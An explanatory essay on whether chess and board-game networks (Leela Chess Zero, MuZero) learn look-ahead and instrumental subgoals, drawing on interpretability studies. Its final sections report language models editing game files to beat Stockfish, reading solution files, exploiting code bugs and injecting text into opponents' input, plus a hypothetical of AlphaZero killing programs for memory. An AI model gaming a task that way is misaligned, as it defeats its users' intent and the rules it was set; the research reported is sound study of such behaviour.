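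Later work on chess gives another reason to distinguish between whether a concept can be decoded from a network and whether the network uses it. Pálsson and Björnsson trained versions of Stockfish's neural network on data that excluded positions with a given feature, such as only one side having a pair of bishops. They then measured how much weaker each version played and compared this with the accuracy of linear probes, which they found to be a "somewhat unreliable" guide to how much a concept matters.

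The Hex results come from one small board, and people had already named the nine patterns. Some evidence suggests that similar patterns matter to networks on larger boards. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents attention maps that show which cells a network draws on most heavily in 19x19 Hex. One map highlights the black stones needed for a winning connection across the board but not the irrelevant ones, and another highlights virtual connections. These maps are selected examples and, like probes, do not show what determines the move.

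What a network can store also depends on its design. *From Images to Connections* (2023) reports that convolutional networks, which process the board as an image, tend to make mistakes when a pattern involves distant parts of the board. Networks that process the board as a graph of connected cells avoid these mistakes. A pattern that is useful for winning may therefore be harder for one kind of network to learn than for another.

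## Leela Chess Zero: evidence that a network looks ahead

A neural network could find a strong chess move by recognising a type of position in which that move usually works, or by representing the moves that would follow and favouring the first because of where they lead. Only the second method would show that the network itself is working towards something through a plan of several moves, which is the highest of the four grades of evidence. Researchers have to switch off the search to test for it, because AlphaZero's search looks ahead by itself and, in Hex, could use a pattern before probes found that pattern in the network.

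The main studies use Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero whose networks anyone can download. The network they examine is a transformer, the design behind language models. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Each of its 15 layers has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Each head sets weights for how much information each square receives from each of the 64 squares, which makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head.

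This network learned by imitating the searches of an earlier Leela network. If it does look ahead, it may have learned to do internally some of what the search does. It has a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess when it plays its policy head's first choice with no search.

### Puzzles that need look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best continuation. They count each player's turn as one move, so the "third move" is the solver's second.

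The researchers discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because simple pattern recognition might be enough to solve those. They also discarded puzzles that the full network failed, since it might not represent the right continuation. About 22,500 puzzles remained, many of them involving sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there, compared with 47% of the original puzzles.

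In one of these puzzles, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If the network looks ahead, the rook's later move to h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

### Patching one square at a time

To test this with activation patching, the researchers run the network on the original puzzle and on a "corrupted" copy with a piece moved, added or removed. They then run the original again, but replace the activations for one square at one layer with those from the corrupted copy. If the winning move's probability drops sharply, the replaced activations held information the network needed.

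To choose a corruption, Jenner and colleagues generated many small random changes and kept those that strongly affected the full network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. Such a change should spoil the winning continuation without disturbing the simpler features that both networks respond to.

In the example, the change is on h6. Patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, where the network has done little more than encode the board. In the middle layers h4 matters most, although White does not move there until the third move. The late layers depend mainly on g6, the destination of the move the network will choose.

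Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. Across all puzzles, patching the third move's destination at layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the corrupted one and the destinations of the first and third moves. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

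The destination of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. The researchers are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may be so obvious in these puzzles that the network doesn't need to represent it much.

### Blocking information about the third move

When the researchers patched the attention heads one at a time, one head, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. It often carries information from the destination square of the third move back to that of the first. In the example, this would be from h4 to g6.

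Jenner and colleagues set only this weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing all 4,095 of the head's other weights had a much smaller effect.

Another experiment tested whether the network's choice of first move depends on the consequences of the third. Some attention heads connect squares in the pattern of a particular piece's moves, and the researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the destination square, except to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the move, but less easily what the rook would do on its new square. In 60% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds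 of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

They also trained a probe to predict the third move's destination from the network's activations, given the destination of the first. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Like the probes of McGrath and colleagues, it only measures correlation, but it supports the causal evidence about the same squares.

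Some form of look-ahead seems a better explanation for these puzzles than a more elaborate learned pattern, such as a knight sacrifice that works when a rook can reach the h-file. The choice of corruptions rules out only patterns that the weaker network also uses. But the rook-head experiment is harder to explain with a learned pattern, because the first move depended on information spreading from the rook's future square along the lines on which a rook moves. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that they found the exact algorithm or that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

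### Longer and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the solver's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the first move in most groups of puzzles. A probe also predicted the seventh move's destination better than the same probe on an untrained network, but its accuracy was low. Cruz suggests that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

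The mechanism varies with the kind of puzzle. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move goes elsewhere, as in the example. When all three moves go to different squares, patching any single head has little effect. The fifth move's destination matters a great deal if the opponent has captured on both squares the solver moved to earlier, but hardly at all if the fifth move lands where the opponent has just moved. The network may therefore have several specialised mechanisms instead of one general procedure for calculating ahead.

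Jenner and colleagues had not tested whether the network compares different lines. Cruz studied this with 609 puzzles and reports that corrupting the squares important to one line often led the network to choose the alternative. This behavior is closer to search, but it does not show that the network works through a tree of possibilities as MCTS does.

### Solutions that the network abandons

The network can represent a winning line without playing it. Sandmann and colleagues read off the top-ranked move at each layer and found many "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once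 the earlier moves had been played.

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and deliver checkmate on Black's next turn. The probabilities of this capture and of two queen retreats change as follows.

| Point in the network | Queen captures on f1 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 6 | 47.9% | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
| After layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
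| After layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The network's final output favors a retreat to c8, after which Stockfish evaluates Black as almost five pawns behind. The value head gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture, but only 1.4% before it. The earlier estimate therefore reflects almost none of any look-ahead the network does before the capture.

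Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests to check whether look-ahead had failed in these puzzles. The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. They then examined 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the first choice at the second-last layer. Cutting the single L12H12 weight displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting the head's other 4,095 weights displaced it in 9.8%. At least some of the correct intermediate choices therefore depended on look-ahead.

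The moves the network abandons usually look risky. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chooses a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to the preference for safe play they found in the later layers.

To test the explanation, they altered the activations on every square:

**h**′ = **h** + α*m***v**

Here **h** is the list of activations for a square, *m* is their average size at that layer, and α sets the strength of the change. **v** is the direction that most increases the policy head's tendency to choose moves that raise a particular Stockfish score. A negative α weakens this tendency.

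The best setting was applied just before the final layer and reduced the emphasis on avoiding the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, so its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger collection, excluding those also in the general set. Random changes of the same size did less well.

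These results support the explanation, but they don't show that caution accounts for every abandoned solution. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the general-set puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover solutions the network had already found. Puzzles also tend to reward aggression, so a change that helps with them might make the network worse in ordinary games, where sacrifices fail more often. The late layers are useful overall, since a player using the second-to-last layer's choices had a rating of 1670 in the researchers' tournament, compared with 2268 for the full network.

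Another possible explanation is that the change simply makes captures and checks more likely. Sandmann and colleagues found that concepts closely linked to such moves tended to produce larger improvements. But three of their four safety-related concepts worked better than this link would predict.

### A means that costs the win

Safety is usually a means to winning in chess, but in the forgotten puzzles the network chooses the safer move even after finding a better one.

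When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of visits went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the policy head would have learned to give that move the highest probability. They probably never did, so the network applied a preference that suited the positions it had trained on.

Search corrects most of these mistakes in play. When search was limited to 8 positions, Leela played the correct first move in 54% of forgotten puzzles. This rose to 92% with 128 positions and 98% with 800.

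### From tactics to mobility

Looking ahead to a forced checkmate is not by itself evidence that a network pursues mobility or space. Checkmate wins the game, so the network can plan for it without valuing any intermediate advantage as a means to winning.

Material is a partial exception, because some puzzles end with the gain of a piece. In one forgotten puzzle, White gives up a rook on g7 and then captures Black's queen on h4. A network that represented this continuation and chose the rook move because of it would come close to planning for an instrumental subgoal. However, the published averages combine such puzzles with checkmate puzzles. Cruz found that some attention heads behave differently when checkmate is near, so results for one kind of puzzle may not hold for the other.

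Research in 2026 has made interventions more precise. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks the layers of a chess network into sparse features, patterns of which only a few are active in any position. It strengthens a feature and measures how this changes the probability of a move and the activity of later features. *Chessformer* (2026) describes features in the human-imitating network Maia-3 that correspond to forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved. Such features are more exact targets for intervention than a whole square or attention head, but the fork and pin features still represent tactics.

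*Playing Dumb* (2026) comes closer to the right kind of experiment. It finds features in Maia-2, an earlier network of the same kind, whose activity best separates positions with a concept from those without it. It then amplifies these features and examines the new move probabilities. But Maia-2 also learned from human moves, so even a clear result for mobility would not show that training to win produced the preference.

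Litman's study of Maia-3 also gives some reason not to equate deeper computation with longer plans. Litman expected that as the network's strength setting rose, its computation might shift towards deeper layers on puzzles needing more look-ahead. The extra shift, compared with the best alternative move, was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three, with overlapping margins of error.

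No study appears to have altered a self-play-trained network's own representation of mobility or space and measured whether the network then played for more of either. Sandmann and colleagues included Stockfish's mobility and space scores among the concepts they tested, but they measured how many puzzles the network solved, not how mobile its pieces became. They also derived the direction for each concept from the policy head's output, so the mobility direction would favour moves that raise Stockfish's mobility score even if the network had no representation of mobility.

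### What an experiment on mobility would need

A suitable experiment would first have to find the network's representation of mobility without using its move choices. Researchers could train a probe on pairs of positions that differ in mobility but have the same material and similar king safety. They would then strengthen or weaken the activations the probe identifies and see whether the value head's estimate rises or falls with them. To test whether the effect is specific to mobility, they would compare it with the effect of equally large changes in random directions or along the directions for other concepts.

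This would show only that mobility affects the evaluation. To test whether the network plays for mobility, the researchers would also have to follow the games for several moves and count the squares its pieces can reach. The preference should fade in games that are already won, as with AlphaZero's queen in Self-capture chess.

A test of planning could use a quiet position in which White can move a rook from a1 to c1, behind a white pawn on c4. The move gains little at first, but on the next turn the pawn can capture on d5 and open the c-file. In a second version, Black's pawn is on d6 instead of d5, so White cannot make this capture. If the network favours the rook move because the file can be opened, it should favour the move less in the second version. Patching the activations on d5 from the second version into the first should have a similar effect, as should blocking the information about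 where the rook could go once the file is open.

This is harder to do with quiet positions than with puzzles. Jenner and colleagues could look for a particular third move because their puzzles had one best continuation. In a quiet position, Black might have ten reasonable replies to the rook move, some of which prevent the capture. Researchers would need to test many positions and average over the likely replies. They would also have to check that moving Black's pawn had not made the rook move worse for an unrelated reason, such as allowing an attack on White's king.

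## MuZero: planning with rules it had to learn

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, searches without the exact rules of the game, using a substitute it learns from its own games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) reported in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that it matched AlphaZero at chess and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same algorithm set new records for mean and median score across 57 Atari video games, where its input was the picture on the screen.

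MuZero is relevant to Omohundro's argument because it seems to remove one of AlphaZero's restrictions. A program that builds its own model of its surroundings might, in principle, learn to represent an off switch.

### One simulated move

The model consists of three functions, which MuZero learns together. The representation function, *h*, turns the observations so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function, *g*, takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. The prediction function, *f*, takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's two heads.

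Suppose MuZero is playing White and its search evaluates moving a rook from a1 to d1. The values below are invented and given from White's point of view.

1. *h* reads the last 100 board positions and produces *s*⁰, a hidden state of 16,384 numbers. The long history helps MuZero predict draws, some of which depend on 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.
2. *f* turns *s*⁰ into move probabilities, and the search selects the rook move using nearly the same rule as AlphaZero.
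3. *g* receives *s*⁰ and the move, encoded as grids that mark a1 as the start and d1 as the destination. It produces the next hidden state, *s*¹.
4. *f* evaluates *s*¹ at 0.20, and the search records this as the average for the rook move.

A later simulation follows the rook move again. MuZero looks up *s*¹, selects a reply for Black, such as knight from f6 to e4, and applies *g* and *f* once more. If the new value is 0.10, the average for the rook move falls to 0.15. MuZero runs 800 of these simulations before each move without using an actual chessboard.

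For training, the program takes a position from a finished game, computes its hidden state and feeds the next five moves of that game through *g*, one after another. The loss for a board game is

*l* = Σ [(*z*ₖ − *v*ₖ)² − **π**ₖᵀ log **p**ₖ] + *c*‖θ‖²

where the sum runs from *k* = 0, the position itself, to *k* = 5. These are the value and policy terms of AlphaZero's loss, extended to positions that MuZero has only imagined. For Atari games, another term compares predicted rewards with real ones.

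This loss does not compare the hidden state with the real board. If White is about to give checkmate whatever Black does, the hidden state can omit a distant pawn without increasing the loss. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the right values, whether or not it resembles the real environment.

### What MuZero still receives about legal moves

| What the search needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
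|---|---|---|
| The position after a move | Exact rules | Dynamics function |
| Legal moves in the current position | Exact rules | Exact list, supplied by the game |
| Legal moves in imagined positions | Exact rules | No list, only the network's probabilities |
| Whether an imagined game is over, and who won | Exact rules | The network's value estimate |

MuZero lacks the rules only in the imagined part of its search, although Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it as playing "without any knowledge of the game rules". In the current position, the game supplies the legal moves and the program rules out all others, so MuZero never plays an illegal move. Further down the tree, it has no list of legal moves. If Black's knight on f6 were pinned to the king, the reply in the example would be illegal, and the search would avoid it only if the network gave it a very low probability. According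 to Schrittwieser and colleagues, the network learns to do this quickly because illegal moves never occur in its training games.

The designers also fixed the list of moves that MuZero can consider. The policy output covers this list, which is somewhat larger than the set of legal chess moves, and the dynamics function accepts moves from the same list. During a real game, ordinary software updates the board, ends the game and supplies the result.

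The difference in the last row of the table affects how a mistaken preference for a subgoal can be corrected. When AlphaZero's search reaches checkmate, it uses the real result, which can counter the network's estimate if that estimate overrates an active rook. MuZero's search uses the network's estimate even at checkmate, and may continue past the end of the game. During play it can only compare estimates with each other, so real results correct a mistaken preference only through further training.

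### How well the model evaluates unfamiliar play

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they added up the rewards the model predicted and compared the total with the real one. In Cart Pole, each step with the pole upright earns a point. If the pole falls after six steps but the model predicts it will stay up for ten, the error is about four points.

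When the agents followed their usual policy, the predictions were almost exact over the shortest sequences, but the errors grew with length, even within the 5 or 10 steps covered in training. The researchers also tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the worse its model predicted the reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

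These errors limit what search can achieve. In another experiment, He and colleagues gave all actions equal initial probabilities and replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model, so the search depended on the model alone. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search with the true rules. Restoring the learned probabilities helped, partly because they seem to keep the search close to actions whose outcomes the model predicts well.

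A chess program with such a model could misjudge an unusual sacrifice, because few of its training games would contain anything similar. But He and colleagues did not study board games, and their measure would not carry over directly to chess. The board-game version of MuZero does not train on reward predictions, since the value already covers the final result. Its model also seems more reliable in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero, planning with its learned model, kept pace with AlphaZero-style planning with the exact rules when both had up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training.

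Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that MuZero's loss can teach the wrong model if the model is stochastic. They found no such problem for a deterministic model, the kind MuZero uses for chess. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) looks for provable guarantees in linear control problems, which are far simpler than board games.

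### Boards decoded from hidden states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on two board games, 9x9 Go and Gomoku (where the first player to connect five stones in a row wins), and on three Atari games, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Each model had an extra decoder network that reconstructed the board or screen from the hidden state. The researchers fed the real moves of a game through the dynamics function and compared the decoded boards and screens with the real ones.

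In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were still good after a few steps but blurred by step 20. The Atari pictures were worse, and small moving objects such as balls and ghosts were blurred or missing. Errors were generally larger for games from the start of training than for recent ones, which agrees with the finding by He and colleagues that the model is least reliable when play differs from the program's current policy.

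As in AlphaZero, the search averages many estimates, so errors in different directions tend to cancel. For example, if the true value is 0.5, estimates of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6 average to exactly 0.5. In Go, the error in the value of a single imagined position grew with depth, but averages over 15 or 30 successive positions were more accurate. Averaging made little difference in Pong, where the errors seem to be consistently in the same direction.

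More search improved play in both board games. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move.

The researchers also decoded positions from inside a Gomoku search tree, and some were impossible. In one, a player had put a stone on an occupied point, and in another, White had completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded boards were blurred, but the value estimates still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the value estimates stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end of the game. The model had not fully learned the rules of Gomoku, but it preserved the information the search needed about who had won.

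Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with MuZero, which pushed the hidden states to contain the board, so an ordinary MuZero might keep less of it. The decoder had little effect on playing strength. With the ordinary version's rating set at 1000, the version with a decoder reached 1089 in Go and 1049 in Gomoku. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) reports that in MountainCar, where a weak car has to climb out of a valley, the hidden states largely reproduced the true arrangement of states even when the model was not trained to recover the state, although some parts were stretched or compressed. But the car's state is just a position and a speed, which is far simpler than a chessboard.

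### Whether MuZero learned material, mobility and king safety

No published study appears to have probed MuZero for material, mobility or king safety. Schrittwieser and colleagues give its chess rating but do not describe its style, so their study lacks even the weakest grade of evidence, a preference visible in play. The case that MuZero learned these concepts rests on its playing strength and the analogy with AlphaZero.

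The analogy is most convincing for material. Both programs learn their value estimates from the results of self-play, using similar networks, and AlphaZero's piece values were close to the conventional ones in three training runs. MuZero could hardly play as well as AlphaZero if its value estimates did not reflect the loss of a rook.

It is less convincing for king safety. The Stockfish score that McGrath and colleagues used combines several factors, including the enemy pieces attacking squares near the king, the shelter around it and the number of pawns nearby. A strong program could weigh these differently, and the same is true of mobility.

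MuZero's hidden state also comes at the end of a deep network, and *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports that deeper layers drift away from human concepts. But MuZero must predict several moves ahead from this state, so it may need to keep track of the pieces in a more readable form than AlphaZero's last layers do.

Researchers have found human concepts in other kinds of chess network. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* describes probes of another superhuman engine, and *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* reports that such concepts can also be decoded from networks that learned to imitate people. These findings make it more likely that probes would work on MuZero. They also make a successful probe weaker evidence about what training to win produces, since networks can also learn these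 concepts by imitation.

Recent studies of other learned models show what a suitable test might look like. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examines IRIS and DIAMOND, two models that learn to predict the next observation in Atari games. Linear probes recovered the state of the game from the models' activations, and altering those activations confirmed that the models use this information. MuZero's training does less to encourage it to represent the game state, because it doesn't have to predict the next screen.

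*From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that probes can accurately separate legal from illegal moves in OthelloGPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. It also cites an earlier finding that a version trained on championship games produced mostly invalid games when researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. Like the agents that He and colleagues tested, that version was unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

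Researchers could train a probe to estimate material from MuZero's hidden states for real positions, then use *g* to simulate capturing a knight. If the probe's estimate rose by about three points, the model would be tracking material through its imagined moves. To test whether its planning depends on material, they could alter the activations behind that estimate and check whether the search chose a different move.

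### A learned model and a fixed list of actions

In chess, MuZero observes only the board, as AlphaZero does, so nothing in training pushes the network to represent an off switch. Unplugging the computer during a game would not teach the network anything either, because a chess game enters the training data only after it finishes.

In Ms. Pacman, MuZero can learn about the end of the game because it can see the ghosts, it can steer away from them, and it earns no more points after losing its last life. MuZero averaged about 243,000 points, compared with about 7,000 for a human player. It could hardly have scored so highly without avoiding the ghosts, so survival is very probably useful to it as a means to points. The algorithm is the same as in chess, and the difference comes from the observations, rewards and actions that its designers supplied.

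MuZero's available actions limit it independently of its observations. Even if it had learned about its power supply, its policy head would give probabilities only for moves in the chess encoding. Its dynamics function also accepts only those moves, so the search could not simulate protecting the power supply. In Atari games, the full set contains 18 joystick actions.

The impossible Gomoku positions show the same gap between what MuZero can model and what it can do. Its search can simulate placing a stone on an occupied point, but the list of legal moves prevents the program from doing so in the real game. The simulated move can still affect play by changing the estimated value of a legal move that comes before it.

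Engineers can give MuZero a different set of actions without changing much about how it learns its model, as they did when they used it for video compression. A more accurate model would help MuZero choose better among those actions, but would not give it new ones.

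## Game programs whose actions reached beyond the board

AlphaZero's chess moves and MuZero's joystick actions are useful only inside the game. Some other programs also aimed to win a game, but their actions could affect the software that ran it or the programs they were playing against. Examples include a 1997 student tournament, a hypothetical scenario about AlphaZero itself and several recent experiments with language models.

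### A distant square in tic-tac-toe

In 1997, a graduate class in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament between the students' programs. They played tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board, with five in a row to win. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, describes what one of the programs did.

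This program was a neural network, whereas most of the others searched through possible continuations. It was produced by evolution, a method that tests many networks, keeps the most successful and copies them with small random changes. The network took the board as input and returned the coordinates of its next move. It calculated these coordinates with an exponential function, so a modest change inside the network could move them a very long way. For example, e³ is about 20, while e¹⁵ is about 3.3 million.

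Evolution produced networks that opened by choosing a square extremely far away. This move did nothing to build a row of five, but it won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. At one byte per square, a board a million squares on each side takes up a terabyte. An opponent that stored only a list of the occupied squares would have needed just a few extra bytes and could have kept playing.

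The network could only name squares, so its actions were almost as limited as AlphaZero's. Its moves had effects beyond the board only because of how the other programs handled them. It had no information about any program's memory. Omohundro's robot resists being unplugged because it can work out what being unplugged would mean. The network's strategy could evolve without such understanding, because some networks happened to name distant squares and a crash counted as a win.

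The distant move is evidence of the weakest grade, a pattern visible in play. Lehman and colleagues do not say how many games it won. The network gained no memory for itself, so the move was closer to disabling an opponent than to acquiring a resource.

### A hypothetical scenario for AlphaZero

The tic-tac-toe story inspired a hypothetical scenario in an online forum debate about Omohundro's argument. One participant had claimed that a chess search would never discover the option of killing other programs on the same computer. Another described how AlphaZero might learn to kill them, even though none of its actions refers to other programs.

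1. AlphaZero's search keeps its tree of positions in memory. Suppose the programmers forgot to limit the tree's size, or set the limit incorrectly, for example by depth instead of by the number of positions.
2. During a game, the tree fills the computer's memory. The operating system shuts down a program to free some, and the program it chooses may not be AlphaZero.
3. The search expands into the freed memory. With a larger tree, its evaluations become more accurate and it wins more often.
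4. Training reinforces the habits that came before those wins. The network learns to spread the search over many moves early in the game, which fills the memory sooner, and to use the extra space afterwards.

The network would only have learned that a certain way of searching tends to produce better results, without ever representing the other programs.

The scenario's author doubted that AlphaZero's network could detect this benefit, which might look like random noise in its value estimates. The author thought the scenario more plausible for related programs whose networks directly control how the search tree grows.

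AlphaZero's published design gives further reasons for doubt. In training, the search runs 800 simulations per move, and each adds at most one position to the tree. If a position has 35 legal moves and the search stores 16 bytes of statistics for each, the tree needs 800 × 35 × 16 = 448,000 bytes, less than half a megabyte. Extra memory would not improve the search, because the number of simulations limits it. On the same assumptions, a one-minute search in a match, at 60,000 positions per second, would need about two gigabytes, but AlphaZero learns from its self-play games, not from matches.

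Self-play would also hide the benefit of freeing memory, because if both sides share the freed memory, both play better and neither gains an advantage. The policy head's loss also doesn't reward it for making the search use more memory.

Another participant objected that the story depends entirely on how the program and the operating system manage memory. A programmer who thought of the problem could prevent it with a simple cap.

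### Language models against Stockfish

In early 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, told seven language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a far stronger player than any of them. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that the models played Black and entered their moves through a shell, a program that accepts typed commands. They could therefore also open and change files on the computer that ran the game.

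The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model, according to Time. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6% of trials. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five (OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview) made no attempt unless the researchers gave them hints.

The models also had a "scratchpad" where they could write out their reasoning, which the researchers could read. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the stored position to give itself a decisive advantage, and Stockfish resigned.

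Klein's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* reports that the model also sometimes ran a second copy of Stockfish to suggest moves, and sometimes replaced the Stockfish it was playing. The second copy fairly closely resembles the tutor that Omohundro's chess robot would pay for, since both are resources outside the game that improve play. One of the positions the model substituted gave Black a queen next to White's king, but White could capture the queen and draw.

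Time also reports reasons to treat the percentages as approximate. o1-preview interfered more often in preliminary tests, but the rate later fell, perhaps because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, and the researchers excluded the earlier results. High demand for R1 made the service unstable during the study, so R1 had less time to reason. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the researchers, said that companies can change a model without telling its testers.

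### Whether the models were cheating

López, in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who objected to the word "cheating". In his view, the models solved the task with the moves available to them, which included rewriting the board. López adds that the models may not have been properly instructed to follow the rules of chess. Breaking an explicit instruction would have been a clearer sign of a problem.

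The wording of the task may also have mattered. According to The Decoder, the researchers believed that describing the opponent as "powerful" was enough to make o1-preview start changing files. According to Klein, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never interfered until the researchers described Stockfish as "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion", after which they interfered more than two-thirds of the time.

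In a later online debate, a critic pointed out that editing a game file is often innocent. A programmer might do it to test whether Stockfish resigns at the right moment, and nothing in Palisade's instructions mentioned a tournament or measuring playing strength. A member of the Palisade team replied that chess has well-known rules and that most of the models followed them in the same setting. They added that OpenAI's newer o3 interfered more often than o1-preview.

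The models' aims matter more here than whether to call this cheating. A model that changed the file may have interpreted the task as a request for a clever trick, in which case it was following instructions, or it may have understood that the user wanted a chess game and pursued the win against the user's wishes. The percentages don't show which explanation is correct. Control of the file was a means to winning in both cases, but only the second resembles the conflict with human wishes in Omohundro's argument.

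### How much depends on the instructions

A tic-tac-toe experiment shows how far the choice of words can change the result. In Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, the model plays X in a position where O already holds two corners and the centre:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| O | X | O |
| X | O | X |
| – | – | – |

O threatens to complete both diagonals, and X can block only one, so X loses against correct play. Malmqvist described the position, the files that ran the game and the available actions to o1, o3-mini and R1, then asked each for a single action. No real game or computer was involved, so the study measured only the models' stated choices.

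| Standing instruction | o1 | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Do anything to succeed | 28% | 36% | 62% |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63% | 81% | 80% |

The percentages show how often each model edited a file instead of making a move or leaving the game. Changing a sentence or two of the instructions could take the same model, with the same possible actions, from never editing a file to editing one about four times in five. When told never to consider a losing move, the models edited files in at most 3% of cases but left the game in 51% to 66%.

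AlphaZero has no equivalent of these instructions, and nobody can change its terminal objective by adding the word "creative".

### Wider actions in many games

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, come closer to isolating the effect of additional actions. They added tools for reading and writing files to text-based games from the TextArena collection, and kept the original actions and the reward for winning unchanged.

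The researchers planted shortcuts among the files, and their software automatically recorded each use. In some games a file contained the solution, and in others the published code had an exploitable error. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

Twelve models each played five series of three games in every setting. On average, they used the coding error in 34.8% of series, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5%, opened the solution file in 12.7% and tried to alter the opponent's input in 3.8%. Averaged over the four shortcuts, the rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's use of one shortcut did not reliably predict its use of another. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the solution file but exploited the coding error in 28% of series.

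In a separate experiment with five models, harder versions of the games generally led to more use of shortcuts. Explicitly forbidding shortcuts reduced their use, but some models still took them, which partly answers the objection to Palisade's study. Describing the opponent as weak or very capable made little difference, unlike in Palisade's chess games, although the models and games also differed.

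The models often needed several games to discover a shortcut. In a series of ten word-guessing games, with memory kept from one game to the next, a model that had used the solution file once almost always used it again. It could learn from earlier games in the series, although its weights did not change.

These rates measure different kinds of behavior. Opening the solution file counts as using the shortcut even if the model was only exploring, whereas inserting text into the opponent's input is harder to explain as exploration. All the models had also finished training before the experiment, so it does not show how a program's goals develop when its designers give it more possible actions.

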